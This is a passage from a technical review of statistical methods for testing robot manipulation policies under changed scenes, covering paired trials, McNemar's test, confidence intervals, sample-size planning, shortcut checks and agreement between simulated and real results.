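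| Change during the approach | Kind | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target moves | counterfactual | −41 | −23.9 to −52.5 |
| Camera shifts | nuisance | −29 | +0.9 to −55.9 |
| Image noise and a covered patch | nuisance | −27 | −17.3 to −67.9 |
| Destination moves | counterfactual | −25 | −13.8 to −52.4 |
| Five irrelevant objects appear | nuisance | −13 | −3.5 to −26.3 |
| Obstacle appears | counterfactual | −4 | −1.8 to −8.3 |
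| Colours change | nuisance | −3 | 0.0 to −24.4 |
| Lighting changes | nuisance | −1 | +0.7 to −7.6 |

Moving the target was the most harmful change for eleven policies. X-VLA lost most when the camera shifted, and two world-action models, Fast-WAM and DiT4DiT, lost most from image noise. Noise reduced Fast-WAM's success rate from 43.4% to 0.3%.

The small effect of the obstacle does not show that the arm avoided it, because Zhang, Jin and colleagues did not measure safety outcomes such as collisions. An arm that knocked the obstacle aside and finished the task would count as a success.

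As in other tests, the size of each change affects the ranking. Each change came in two fixed versions. HiMem-WAM's success rates differed by 36.4 points between the two versions of a moved destination, although the versions also used different cases. The simulator checked each changed scene for problems such as collisions and hidden objects, but people had not finished checking that every task could still be completed, so some of the losses may come from impossible tasks.

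### Queued actions

Many policies carry out several actions from each chunk before taking in a new image. When the scene changes, some actions chosen from the old image are still in the queue. In the six policies with detailed logs, the arm carried out an average of 2.0 to 7.5 such actions after the change.

If these outdated actions caused the failures, more frequent observation should help. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested this with four policies on 800 of the pairs, varying the number of actions between observations. In all 18 settings, success was still 11.1 to 23.0 points lower with the change. π0.5's success fell by about 13 points whether it received a new image every two, four or eight actions.

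X-VLA's success rate fell least when it observed most often, by 11.1 points, but that was from only 21.9% without any change to 10.8% with one. With 16 actions between observations, the rate fell 21.2 points, from 60.4% to 39.2%. X-VLA also planned fewer actions at a time when it observed more often, so this experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

A new image helps only if the policy can use it. In a separate experiment, the researchers ran 1,000 camera cases in three ways: with the original view throughout, with the new view from the start, and with a switch from the original view to the new one partway through.

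| Policy | Original view | New view from the start | Switch partway |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

X-VLA and π0.5 did even worse when they had the new view from the start, with no outdated actions. For these two, the unfamiliar view was the main problem, and progress made under the old view helped a little.

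### What the four outcomes show

Each pair of trials has four possible outcomes. The 8,000 pairs for MolmoAct2, the VLA with the highest success rate after a change, divide among them as follows.

| | Succeeds with the change | Fails with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without the change | 5,091 | 1,336 |
| Fails without the change | 264 | 1,309 |

The policy succeeded in 5,091 + 1,336 = 6,427 episodes without the change, or 80.3%, and in 5,091 + 264 = 5,355 with it, or 66.9%. Pairs with the same outcome twice cancel out, so the fall depends only on the other two groups:

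(1,336 − 264) / 8,000 = 13.4 percentage points

The share of successes lost has a different denominator, namely the episodes that succeeded without the change:

1,336 / 6,427 = 20.8%

These counts also show how much the pairing helped. If b pairs succeed only without the change and c only with it, the standard error of the fall is

√{[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n}

This gives 0.48 points for MolmoAct2. With separate episodes and the same success rates, it would be 0.69 points, and getting it down to 0.48 would take about twice as many episodes.

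SmolVLA's success rate fell by 11.0 points, the smallest fall of the fourteen policies, but this does not make it the most robust. Its success rate without the change was only 26.1% (2,086 of 8,000 episodes), which limited how far it could fall. With the change, it failed in 1,170 of those 2,086 episodes, or 56.1%, the largest share of any policy.

The share lost can mislead too, because not every lost success is due to the change. Even a slight difference in the scene alters the arm's path, and a policy that often fails may then fail by chance. When the camera shifted partway through, HiMem-WAM lost 66 successes, or 9% of its original successes, but gained 67, so its success rate hardly changed. A tester should therefore report all four counts. SmolVLA's 1,170 losses far outnumber its 287 gains, so chance alone cannot explain them.

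### Checking that the pairs really match

Two episodes with the same number and random seed may still start from different states. *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Islam, 2026) demonstrated this in LIBERO with scripted stand-ins for policies. The software ran four simulations side by side, and each moved on to a new starting state whenever its episode ended. When some episodes ended early, the second round used starting states 20, 5, 22 and 7 instead of 4, 5, 6 and 7. Two policies that finish episodes at different times could therefore be tested from different starting states under the same episode numbers. When all the episodes in a run had the same length, the starting states matched in all 160 pairs.

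Islam also constructed an example, with invented figures, to show how much wrong matching can distort a result. With correct matching, 40 pairs give a difference of 15 points and a p-value of 0.109, which is weak evidence. Wrong matching raises the difference to 40 points and lowers the p-value to 0.00003. How often this happens in published work is unknown. The remedy is to log the actual starting state of each episode and compare the logs before calculating anything.

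Pairs can also break when a simulator fails to build a scene. *ChunkTrust* (2026) compares two ways of running π0.5 on 50 tasks, each in an easy and a hard setting. Only 62 of the 100 combinations kept exact pairs, so the paper reports the gain separately for all episodes (6.8 points) and for the exact pairs (7.6 points).

Testers can't restore a scene perfectly on a real robot, but they can keep paired episodes similar by marking the objects' positions on the table, photographing each start and fixing the policy's random seed. Randomising which episode of each pair comes first also helps. If all the unchanged episodes run in the morning and all the changed ones in the afternoon, a difference in daylight will look like an effect of the change.

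### A test for a small number of pairs

Suppose a tester runs 20 pairs of trials on a real arm, each with the cube first in its training position and then in a new one. The arm succeeds in both trials in nine pairs and fails in both in three. In seven pairs it succeeds only with the cube in the training position, and in one pair only with the cube in the new position. The success rate therefore falls by (7 − 1)/20, or 30 percentage points, but that difference comes from only the eight pairs in which the two outcomes differed.

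McNemar's test uses only those eight. If the change made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) × (1/2)^(b + c), summed from i = 0 to the smaller of b and c

Here C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m. With b = 7 and c = 1, the p-value is 2 × (1 + 8)/256, or about 0.07. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Twenty pairs are too few to tell whether the change is harmless.

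At the 5% threshold, the test needs at least six pairs that disagree to give a significant result. Five pairs that all disagree in the same direction give p = 0.06, and six give p = 0.03. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), which uses the test on real-robot trials with matched starting conditions and seeds, switches to a standard approximation when 25 or more pairs disagree.

### Intervals and clustered episodes

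A p-value does not show how large an effect might be, so the tester should also give an interval. For a success or reach rate p̂ in n independent episodes, a common 95% interval, called the Wilson interval, is

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

In the swap test by Zhang, Li and colleagues, π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes, or 21%. The formula gives an interval of about 16% to 27%.

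This interval is too narrow as an estimate of how often π0.5 reaches moved objects in general. The 200 episodes covered only five tasks, each with 20 starting states and two random seeds. In the longer run described earlier, with 50 episodes per task, the reach rates for these five objects were 50%, 42%, 28%, 0% and 0%. Episodes with the same object tend to end the same way, so more episodes with these five would reveal little about other objects.

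A rough correction treats each task as a single observation. The five rates average 24%, with a standard deviation of 23 points, so the standard error is 23/√5, or about 10 points. With only five observations, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the mean, from zero to about 53%. Treating the 250 episodes as independent would give 19% to 30%, but that narrower range is reasonable only for a claim about these five objects.

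Even with larger samples, the estimated uncertainty depends on whether individual cases or whole tasks are resampled. In the camera experiment, X-VLA did 11.1 points better when the view switched partway through than when it was new from the start. Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the data with replacement and recalculating the result. Resampling individual cases gave an interval of 9.2 to 13.1 points. Resampling the 40 underlying tasks, keeping each task's cases together, gave a wider interval of 6.4 to 17.0 points.

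Repeated runs of one scene need the same care. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) has three pairs for each test seed. McNemar's test would treat these pairs as independent and could give p-values that are too small, so the paper relies on intervals computed by resampling whole seeds. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a robot does several jobs in a row without a reset, so each job depends on the state left by the last. The paper advises treating the whole run as the unit, or allowing for the dependence, and warns that such corrections can be unreliable with few runs. The interval from zero to 53% is likewise only approximate, because it is based on five tasks.

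### How many scenes and how many episodes

Precision grows slowly with the number of episodes. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, ten episodes of a task give an uncertainty of about ±30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%. A hundred episodes reduce this to about ±10 points, and the paper recommends at least 100 episodes for differences smaller than 10 points.

For matched pairs, the number needed depends on how often the two outcomes disagree. Let q be the share of pairs that disagree and δ the fall to be detected. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the approximate number of pairs is

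n = [1.96 √q + 0.84 √(q − δ²)]² / δ²

If the true values were q = 0.4 and δ = 0.3, as in the 20-pair example, the tester would need about 33 pairs, or a few more for the exact test.

The tester also has to choose between more scenes and more attempts at each scene. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, give a planning formula for comparing two robots, which works equally well for two conditions. Let σ² be the variance in difficulty between scenes, B the variance due to chance in a single attempt, J the number of attempts per scene and s the share of scenes used in both conditions. The number of scenes per condition is then at least

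K = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² [(1 − s) σ² + B/J] / δ²

Extra attempts reduce only the B term. For example, a test might need to detect a difference of 20 points when the average success rate is 60% and success rates vary between scenes with a standard deviation of 20 points. Then σ² is 0.04 and B is 0.20.

| Design | Scenes per condition | Episodes per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Different scenes, one attempt each | 95 | 95 |
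| Different scenes, five attempts each | 32 | 160 |
| Same scenes, one attempt each | 79 | 79 |
| Same scenes, five attempts each | 16 | 80 |

Repeating each scene wastes episodes when the two conditions use different scenes. When both use the same scenes, running 16 scenes five times each seems to give as much precision as running 79 scenes once each. But this assumes that a scene's difficulty affects both conditions equally. The effect of moving an object on π0.5 varied widely between objects, so in such a test the 16 scenes would give less precision than the formula predicts.

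Gläßer and colleagues tried their method on two mobile robots, Spot and Stretch, which opened doors and drawers in randomly assembled shelves. In scenes that both robots attempted, Spot opened 92.7% of the drawers and Stretch 58.1%. But in small random subsets of scenes, Spot's rate was as low as 65.0% and Stretch's as high as 70.7%, which would have reversed the ranking. With all 568 trials, they could reliably detect only differences of at least 33 percentage points for doors and 23 for drawers.

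Detecting large effects takes far fewer episodes. On a fixed tenth of the LIBERO-MAX pairs, every policy's success rates and drop in success were within 2.4 percentage points of the full results.

### Several comparisons and a fixed plan

A tester who tries many changes will eventually find a statistically significant effect by chance. If eight changes are harmless and each is tested independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Comparing every pair of fourteen policies takes 91 tests, so at the same level we would expect four or five false alarms if the policies were all equally good.

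Holm's correction adjusts p-values for multiple comparisons. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the first by m, the second by m − 1 and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the tester raises it to match. For example, p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.20 become 0.016, 0.036, 0.06 and 0.20, so the third result is no longer significant at the 0.05 level. Zhang, Jin and colleagues used this correction when they compared policies.

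A correction for multiple comparisons works only if the tester decides in advance which comparisons to group together. *Measure First, Then Allocate* (2026), a paper on software agents, takes its groups from a registered analysis plan, so the authors cannot regroup the comparisons to favour a result. Without such a plan, a tester could test eight changes, report the two that worked, and correct for two comparisons instead of eight.

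The evaluator also has to fix the number of pairs, or at least the rule for stopping, before the trials begin. In the real-arm example, running five more pairs after seeing p = 0.07 and then testing again would increase the chance of a false alarm, which is finding a difference when there is none. In large samples, testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches raises the false-alarm rate to about 14%. Sequential tests account for repeated looks and let the evaluator stop early when the evidence is clear. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) develops one for comparing robot policies by success or failure, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to graded scores for partial progress.

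For a reaching test, the plan can fit on a page. It should list the main measure (such as the reach rate), the changes to be tested, the number of scenes and attempts, the unit for calculating uncertainty, and the comparisons to be corrected together for multiple testing. It should also include a rule for trials that go wrong for reasons unrelated to the policy. If a cable comes loose, for instance, the tester should repeat both episodes of the pair, whether or not the arm was about to succeed.

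## Checking that the test itself is sound

Matched trials can show that a change affected a policy's results, but not that the test measures what the tester intended. A policy might pass without the ability being tested, the software might fail to apply the change, or the simulator might behave unlike a real robot. A tester can check for each problem, and most of the checks take little work compared with the main trials.

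### Can a policy without the ability pass?

One check is to build a policy that lacks the ability the test is meant to measure and see how well it scores. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, did this for five simulated benchmarks, including LIBERO. Their model has about 90 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for OpenVLA. It has an image encoder and a small network that outputs actions, but no language encoder and no large-scale training on robot data. It looks up a learned code by task number instead of reading the instruction. The table shows success rates on LIBERO.

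| Suite | Small model, best version | Small model, final version | OpenVLA | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.0% | 98.2% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Object | 100.0% | 99.4% | 88.4% | 100.0% |
| Goal | 98.8% | 94.8% | 79.2% | 99.5% |
| Long | 92.4% | 88.0% | 53.7% | 98.8% |

The researchers saved several versions of the model during training and reported the one with the highest test score. This inflates the reported score, but LIBERO has no separate validation set and its rules allow this kind of selection. The final version, which was not chosen by test score, still outperforms OpenVLA on every suite.

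A high LIBERO score is therefore not enough to show that a policy understands language, though high-scoring VLAs may still understand it. Jiang, Tan and colleagues compare the benchmark to a written driving test that people can pass by memorising the answers, although many who pass can also drive.

The small model received a task number, which identifies the task as well as a sentence does. It scored 98.8% on the Goal suite, whereas the VLAs described earlier scored about 10% or less without an instruction. Its result therefore does not mean that the instruction is unnecessary.

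The small model did much worse on two of the other benchmarks. It scored 18.8% on RoboCasa's kitchen tasks, where the best published result is 79.2%, and about 60% on the two-armed tasks of RoboTwin 2.0, where the best is about 96%. The paper concludes that these benchmarks have no such shortcut, but one failed attempt is weak evidence. On SimplerEnv, a simulated copy of real robot set-ups, a version of the model that also took instructions as input scored 0%, but a still smaller policy trained on different data reached 94.8%, as described below.

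One way to check a moved-cube test is to run a policy with no camera. If the cube is equally likely to appear in any of four places, including its training place, this policy can reach it in about a quarter of the episodes by always going to the training place. A reach rate near 25% is therefore no evidence that a policy uses the cube's position.

### Is the drop due to the shift?

Jiang, Tan and colleagues object that LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus alter scenes and instructions so much that the inputs fall outside the training distribution. A drop in success could then come from weak generalisation rather than from developers tuning their policies too closely to the official LIBERO test. To measure this overfitting, they made changes that stay within the range of the training data.

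Their main example is CALVIN, a simulated benchmark that gives a robot five instructions in a row and scores it by the average number of tasks it completes. In the version they used, policies train on three tables and are tested on a fourth. The blocks can start anywhere within a range during training, but the official test always uses the same starting poses. The researchers drew new poses from the training range and kept everything else fixed.

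| Policy | Tasks completed, official poses | Tasks completed, new poses | Fall | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 3.14 | 1.03 | 25% |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 23% |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 1.87 | 0.50 | 21% |

Each result comes from 1,000 sequences, and the 95% interval for X-VLA's fall is 0.89 to 1.16 tasks. According to the paper, later policies fell further. But the three policies lost similar shares of their original scores, so the table is only weak evidence that newer policies are more closely tuned to the test.

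The policies trained on the whole range of poses, so the training data doesn't favour the official ones. The falls in performance arose either because developers chose designs and saved versions that happened to suit the official poses, or simply because those poses are easier for any policy. A scripted controller that knows where the blocks are could help show which, because it should do equally well on both sets of poses if they are equally easy.

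A claim that a change stays inside the training range needs evidence from the training data. For a block-stacking task in SimplerEnv, Jiang, Tan and colleagues reversed the instruction from "green on yellow" to "yellow on green". They counted 41 training demonstrations with the first order and 30 with the second, so the claim is well supported for this change. In another change, the blocks to be stacked started on top of other blocks, and X-VLA's success rate fell from 59.7% to 31.3%. The evidence that this change stays inside the training range is mainly that some instructions contain words such as "tower", which doesn't show how often the robot had to pick up a block from that height. The test also has a single fixed camera, which makes height hard to judge, and the researchers suggest that the policies may act as if every block sits on the table.

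Which design to use depends on the question. If a developer wants to know whether a benchmark score holds for other cases like those in training, the changes should stay inside the training range. If the cube was always on the left in training, however, no change inside that range can separate "go left" from "go to the cube", so the tester has to leave it. Using both designs divides the total fall into two parts:

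S_official − S_outside = (S_official − S_inside) + (S_inside − S_outside)

S_official is the score on the official test, and S_inside and S_outside are the scores under new conditions inside and outside the training range. Suppose X-VLA completed an average of 2.5 tasks with poses outside the range. That would be 1.67 tasks fewer than on the official test, but 1.03 of that drop had already appeared with new poses inside the range, so leaving the range could account for only the remaining 0.64.

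Jiang, Tan and colleagues drew new starting states for LIBERO from the generator that had produced the official ones, and ran 10,000 episodes for each of three policies. The success rates all changed by less than one percentage point. Memorised starting states therefore cannot explain why π0.5 reached so few objects after the objects swapped places.

Scores can also differ by chance. The same audit found that only 19.8% of the claimed improvements on LIBERO were large enough to be proved significant from the published averages alone. The rest may still be real and might be significant in a paired test, but that test needs the outcome of each episode, which an average leaves out. Publishing those outcomes would let other researchers run the test.

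### Was the training data truly different?

A shifted test measures generalisation only if the policy has not trained on something very close to the test. Policies for SimplerEnv's WidowX arm usually train on real demonstrations and are then tested in simulation. A high score from one of these policies suggests that it can cope with a large change in its inputs. But the benchmark does not restrict the training data, so a policy could also train on simulated data close to the test.

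Jiang, Tan and colleagues used this freedom deliberately. For each of the benchmark's four WidowX tasks, they trained a policy with 22 million parameters on 120 scripted demonstrations, recorded in the test simulator itself. Each task has 24 fixed starting states, and five demonstrations began close to each one, with the objects shifted by about 2.5 mm and turned by up to 15°. The four policies together succeeded in 91 of 96 test episodes. X-VLA, which has 900 million parameters and was trained much more broadly, had a published score of 92 out of 96.

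The researchers do not claim that the small policies are as good as X-VLA. They had adjusted their demonstrations to get a high score on these starting states, so 91 out of 96 is not an estimate of how the policies would do elsewhere. The result shows that readers cannot tell from the score alone whether a policy generalised from distant data or was trained on data close to the test. The researchers recommend that benchmarks either restrict the training data or ask developers to report how close it is to the test.

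For a reaching test, the tester can calculate this closeness. If xᵢ is the target's position in test episode i and tⱼ is its position in demonstration j, the distance to the nearest training example is

dᵢ = minⱼ ‖xᵢ − tⱼ‖

In the SimplerEnv experiment, this distance was only a few millimetres. The minimum should cover only demonstrations in which the robot was asked for the same object, because the arm may have visited a spot many times for another object. A second minimum over all the demonstrations would show whether the arm could have reached the spot by repeating a movement from the demonstrations.

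Some benchmarks supply their own training data. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark whose simulated demonstrations all come from a virtual green-screen room with limited variation. The company tested policies both in conditions like those in training and with new objects, layouts or backgrounds. Under the new conditions, its best policy's success rate fell from 53.9% to 34.3% overall, and from 90% to 0% on putting a cup on a plate. The benchmark separates the new conditions only from the data it supplies, so a policy's earlier pretraining could still have included similar scenes.

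### Would the test catch a known shortcut?

If every policy passes a test, either none of them uses the shortcut or the test cannot detect it. To find out which, the tester can plant a cue in the training scenes, train a policy on them, and check that the test detects the policy's reliance on the cue. The experiments that tied the camera viewpoint to the task did this, as did those that gave a policy its own previous action as input.

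In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a simulated task in which one arm picks up a red cube from a random position and passes it to a second arm. They added six other cubes as distractors, kept them in the same places throughout training, and removed them for the test. They used ACT, an imitation-learning method that predicts chunks of actions, and also trained versions with varied distractors. Each row of the table averages three training runs with 50 test episodes each.

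| Distractors in training | Distractors in the test | Touched the red cube | Lifted it | Passed it over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six, always the same | the same six | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| Six, always the same | none | 87% | 54% | 23% |
| Always six, varied colours and places | none | 75% | 59% | 34% |
| One to six, varied colours and places | none | 100% | 98% | 91% |

The test clearly separates the policies trained with fixed distractors from those trained with one to six varied distractors, although none of the policies had trained on a scene without distractors. Varying the colours and positions of the cubes helped little when there were always six.

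The size of the fall also depends on what the tester records. Removing the fixed distractors lowered the touch rate by 12 percentage points and the rate of complete transfers by 66, so a test that recorded only touches would have missed most of the fall. When an arm touched the cube, it went on to lift it 97% of the time with the distractors and 62% of the time without them.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe this as causal confusion. But the distractors never moved while the red cube's position varied, so the policy could not have used the distractors to tell where to reach. The policy may have failed because the scene looked unfamiliar, which would be a capability failure. To check whether a test can detect a wrong goal, the tester needs a cue that predicts the destination, such as a blue block that always stands beside the target during training. If the tester then moves the block away,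 a policy that has learned to follow it will go to the wrong place.

A policy won't necessarily use a planted cue, and in the viewpoint experiments SmolVLA never did. Scripted controllers avoid this uncertainty because their rules are known. In the cube example, the tester can script "go left", "go to red" and "go to the cube", run all three through the test and check that the software labels each one correctly.

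Known cases also show how far to trust a positive result. Let s be the share of policies with the shortcut that the test flags, f the share of sound policies that it flags by mistake, and b the share of all policies that have the shortcut. The probability that a flagged policy really has the shortcut is

sb / [sb + f(1 − b)]

Suppose a test flags 90% of the policies that have the shortcut (s = 0.9) and 10% of those that don't (f = 0.1). If only one policy in ten has the shortcut, the probability that a flagged policy has it is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or 50%.

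### Does the test software deliver the change?

A mistake in the code can invalidate a well-designed test. As described earlier, the released LIBERO-PRO code gave policies the original instruction while the simulator checked whether they had completed a new task. Chen and colleagues found that the test code took the instruction from each task file's name, which still described the old task, although the benchmark writes the new instruction inside the file.

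The same mistake that made policies look too poor at new tasks also made them look too robust to reworded instructions. The policy received the original wording in the rewording test too, so the test repeated the normal one and any policy that did well on LIBERO would pass. With the corrected code, π0.5 still succeeded in 90.8% to 99.0% of episodes with reworded instructions across the four suites.

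A tester can catch this kind of error by logging the exact instruction and first image that the policy receives. The settings file records only what the software was supposed to send, so it cannot replace this log. A scripted controller that reads the same instruction as the policy provides a second check. Chen and colleagues ran one on the Object suite's new tasks, so its high success rate also showed that the new instructions were arriving.

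Missing files can cause a similar problem. LIBERO-PRO also has a test with altered environments, but the public release lacks the files, so Chen and colleagues reported no results for that test. If a program loaded the original scene in place of a missing one, the score would be misleadingly high.

The tester should also rerun the unchanged test with the same software as the changed one. X-VLA's published result is 92 successes in 96 SimplerEnv episodes. Even if all four failures were in the 24 stacking episodes, it succeeded in at least 20 of those, or 83%. When Jiang, Tan and colleagues ran the unchanged stacking task, X-VLA succeeded in 59.7% of episodes. They point out that several published evaluations allow the robot more time. With raised blocks, X-VLA succeeded in 31.3% of their episodes, a fall of 28 points. Comparison with the published result would have suggested a fall of more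 than 50 points.

### Do simulated results predict real ones?

Most of the shifted tests in this field run in simulation, so their results matter for real robots only if the two agree. Researchers commonly measure agreement in two ways. The Pearson correlation, r, is 1 if real scores rise in a perfect straight line with simulated ones and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how badly a simulator misorders the policies. If Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i among n policies, then

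MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · wᵢⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is 1 if simulation and reality rank policies i and j in different orders, and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 80%, 60% and 30%, and the simulator reverses the first two. Each of those two contributes 0.2 and the third contributes nothing, so the MMRV is 0.4/3, or about 0.13. A perfect ranking gives 0.

*REALM*, the benchmark that adapts the taxonomy of Gao and colleagues, compares nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated episodes. The pairs cover three VLAs, seven tasks and five visual or behavioural changes, and the score is the robot's progress through the stages of each task. Real and simulated scores correlated strongly, both overall and under each change, with p-values below 0.001. The comparison does not cover the benchmark's other ten changes, including those that alter only the instruction.

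A strong correlation between simulated and real scores does not prove that a simulator predicts the effect of a change. Suppose a robot's real success rates on three tasks are 90%, 60% and 30%, and a change lowers each by 10 points. The simulator gives 90%, 60% and 30% both with and without the change, so it doesn't show the effect. Across all six results, the correlation is still 0.98, because the tasks that are easier for the real robot are also easier in simulation. The tester should also compare the drop in success rate in simulation with the drop on the real robot.

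Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) comes closer to this by comparing types of change. Its simulator is a video model that generates what the robot's cameras would show as the robot moves. The researchers created each shifted test by editing the first image, for example to add a soft toy, and then let the policy act in the generated video. They then built the same scenes in the real world. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials on a two-armed robot.

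For the policy that did best in normal conditions, the simulator correctly predicted that distractors would do the least harm, a new background more and an unfamiliar target object the most. Across the types of change, r was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06. This is encouraging, but with only four data points, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur about 14% of the time even if simulated and real results were unrelated.

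Google DeepMind also compared five versions of its policy under each type of change. Predicted and real success rates correlated strongly, especially for backgrounds and distractors. With unfamiliar target objects, all five versions did so badly that they were hard to tell apart. The comparison is therefore weakest for the study's only counterfactual change, the one that required the robot to pick up something different. *REALM* had a similar problem, as its GR00T model scored too low for most changes to have a measurable effect.

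The generated videos can still suggest why a policy fails. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy approached a familiar banana instead, and many of the failures with unfamiliar objects were similar. But the video model sometimes makes an object appear from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else, which could change where the gripper goes. Its predicted success rates were also lower than the real ones. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports that another learned simulator gave scores slightly above the real ones, in tests that used only starting positions from the simulator's training range.

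X Square Robot tested one policy, trained only on real demonstrations, on eight tasks in both reality and simulation. The correlation (r) between real and simulated success rates was 0.96 across five general tasks, but 0.74 once three tasks needing more precision were included. For progress scores, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.84. In one of the precision tasks, putting a pair of glasses on a shelf, the policy succeeded in 70% of real episodes and none of the simulated ones.

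Similar success rates can hide different behaviour. In a task with a spoon and a bowl, the same policy succeeded in 100% of real episodes and 80% of simulated ones. The real robot picked up the spoon at the first attempt, while the simulated one needed about ten attempts in the example shown and retried in nearly every episode. Comparing the hand's paths and how direct they were would have exposed the difference. The study compared reality and simulation only in a copy of the original room, so it does not show that the benchmark's fall from 53.9% to 34.3% would occur on a real robot.

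A simulator's agreement with reality may not carry over to new policies or scenes. *PolaRiS* (2025) found a strong correlation between simulated and real results in six pairs of environments, with 20 real episodes per policy in each. *SimFoundry* (2026) tested both its own simulator and PolaRiS on another set of real-world policies. Its own average correlation was 0.911, more than 0.59 higher than that of PolaRiS, which implies a figure below about 0.33 for PolaRiS. Agreement can also depend on the skill. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects but less certain results for opening and closing things.

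*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) found that a moderate amount of further training on simulated data before the test strengthened the correlation between simulated and real results, but that too much could make a policy fit fixed movements and hide how well it generalises. The paper also recommends choosing simulated changes whose relative difficulty matches that of the real ones.

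In the 2021 study with the three-jointed finger, simulated scores on the hardest colours predicted results on the real robot for simple reaching. A tester with a different arm needs a new comparison, with real matched pairs for each important change.
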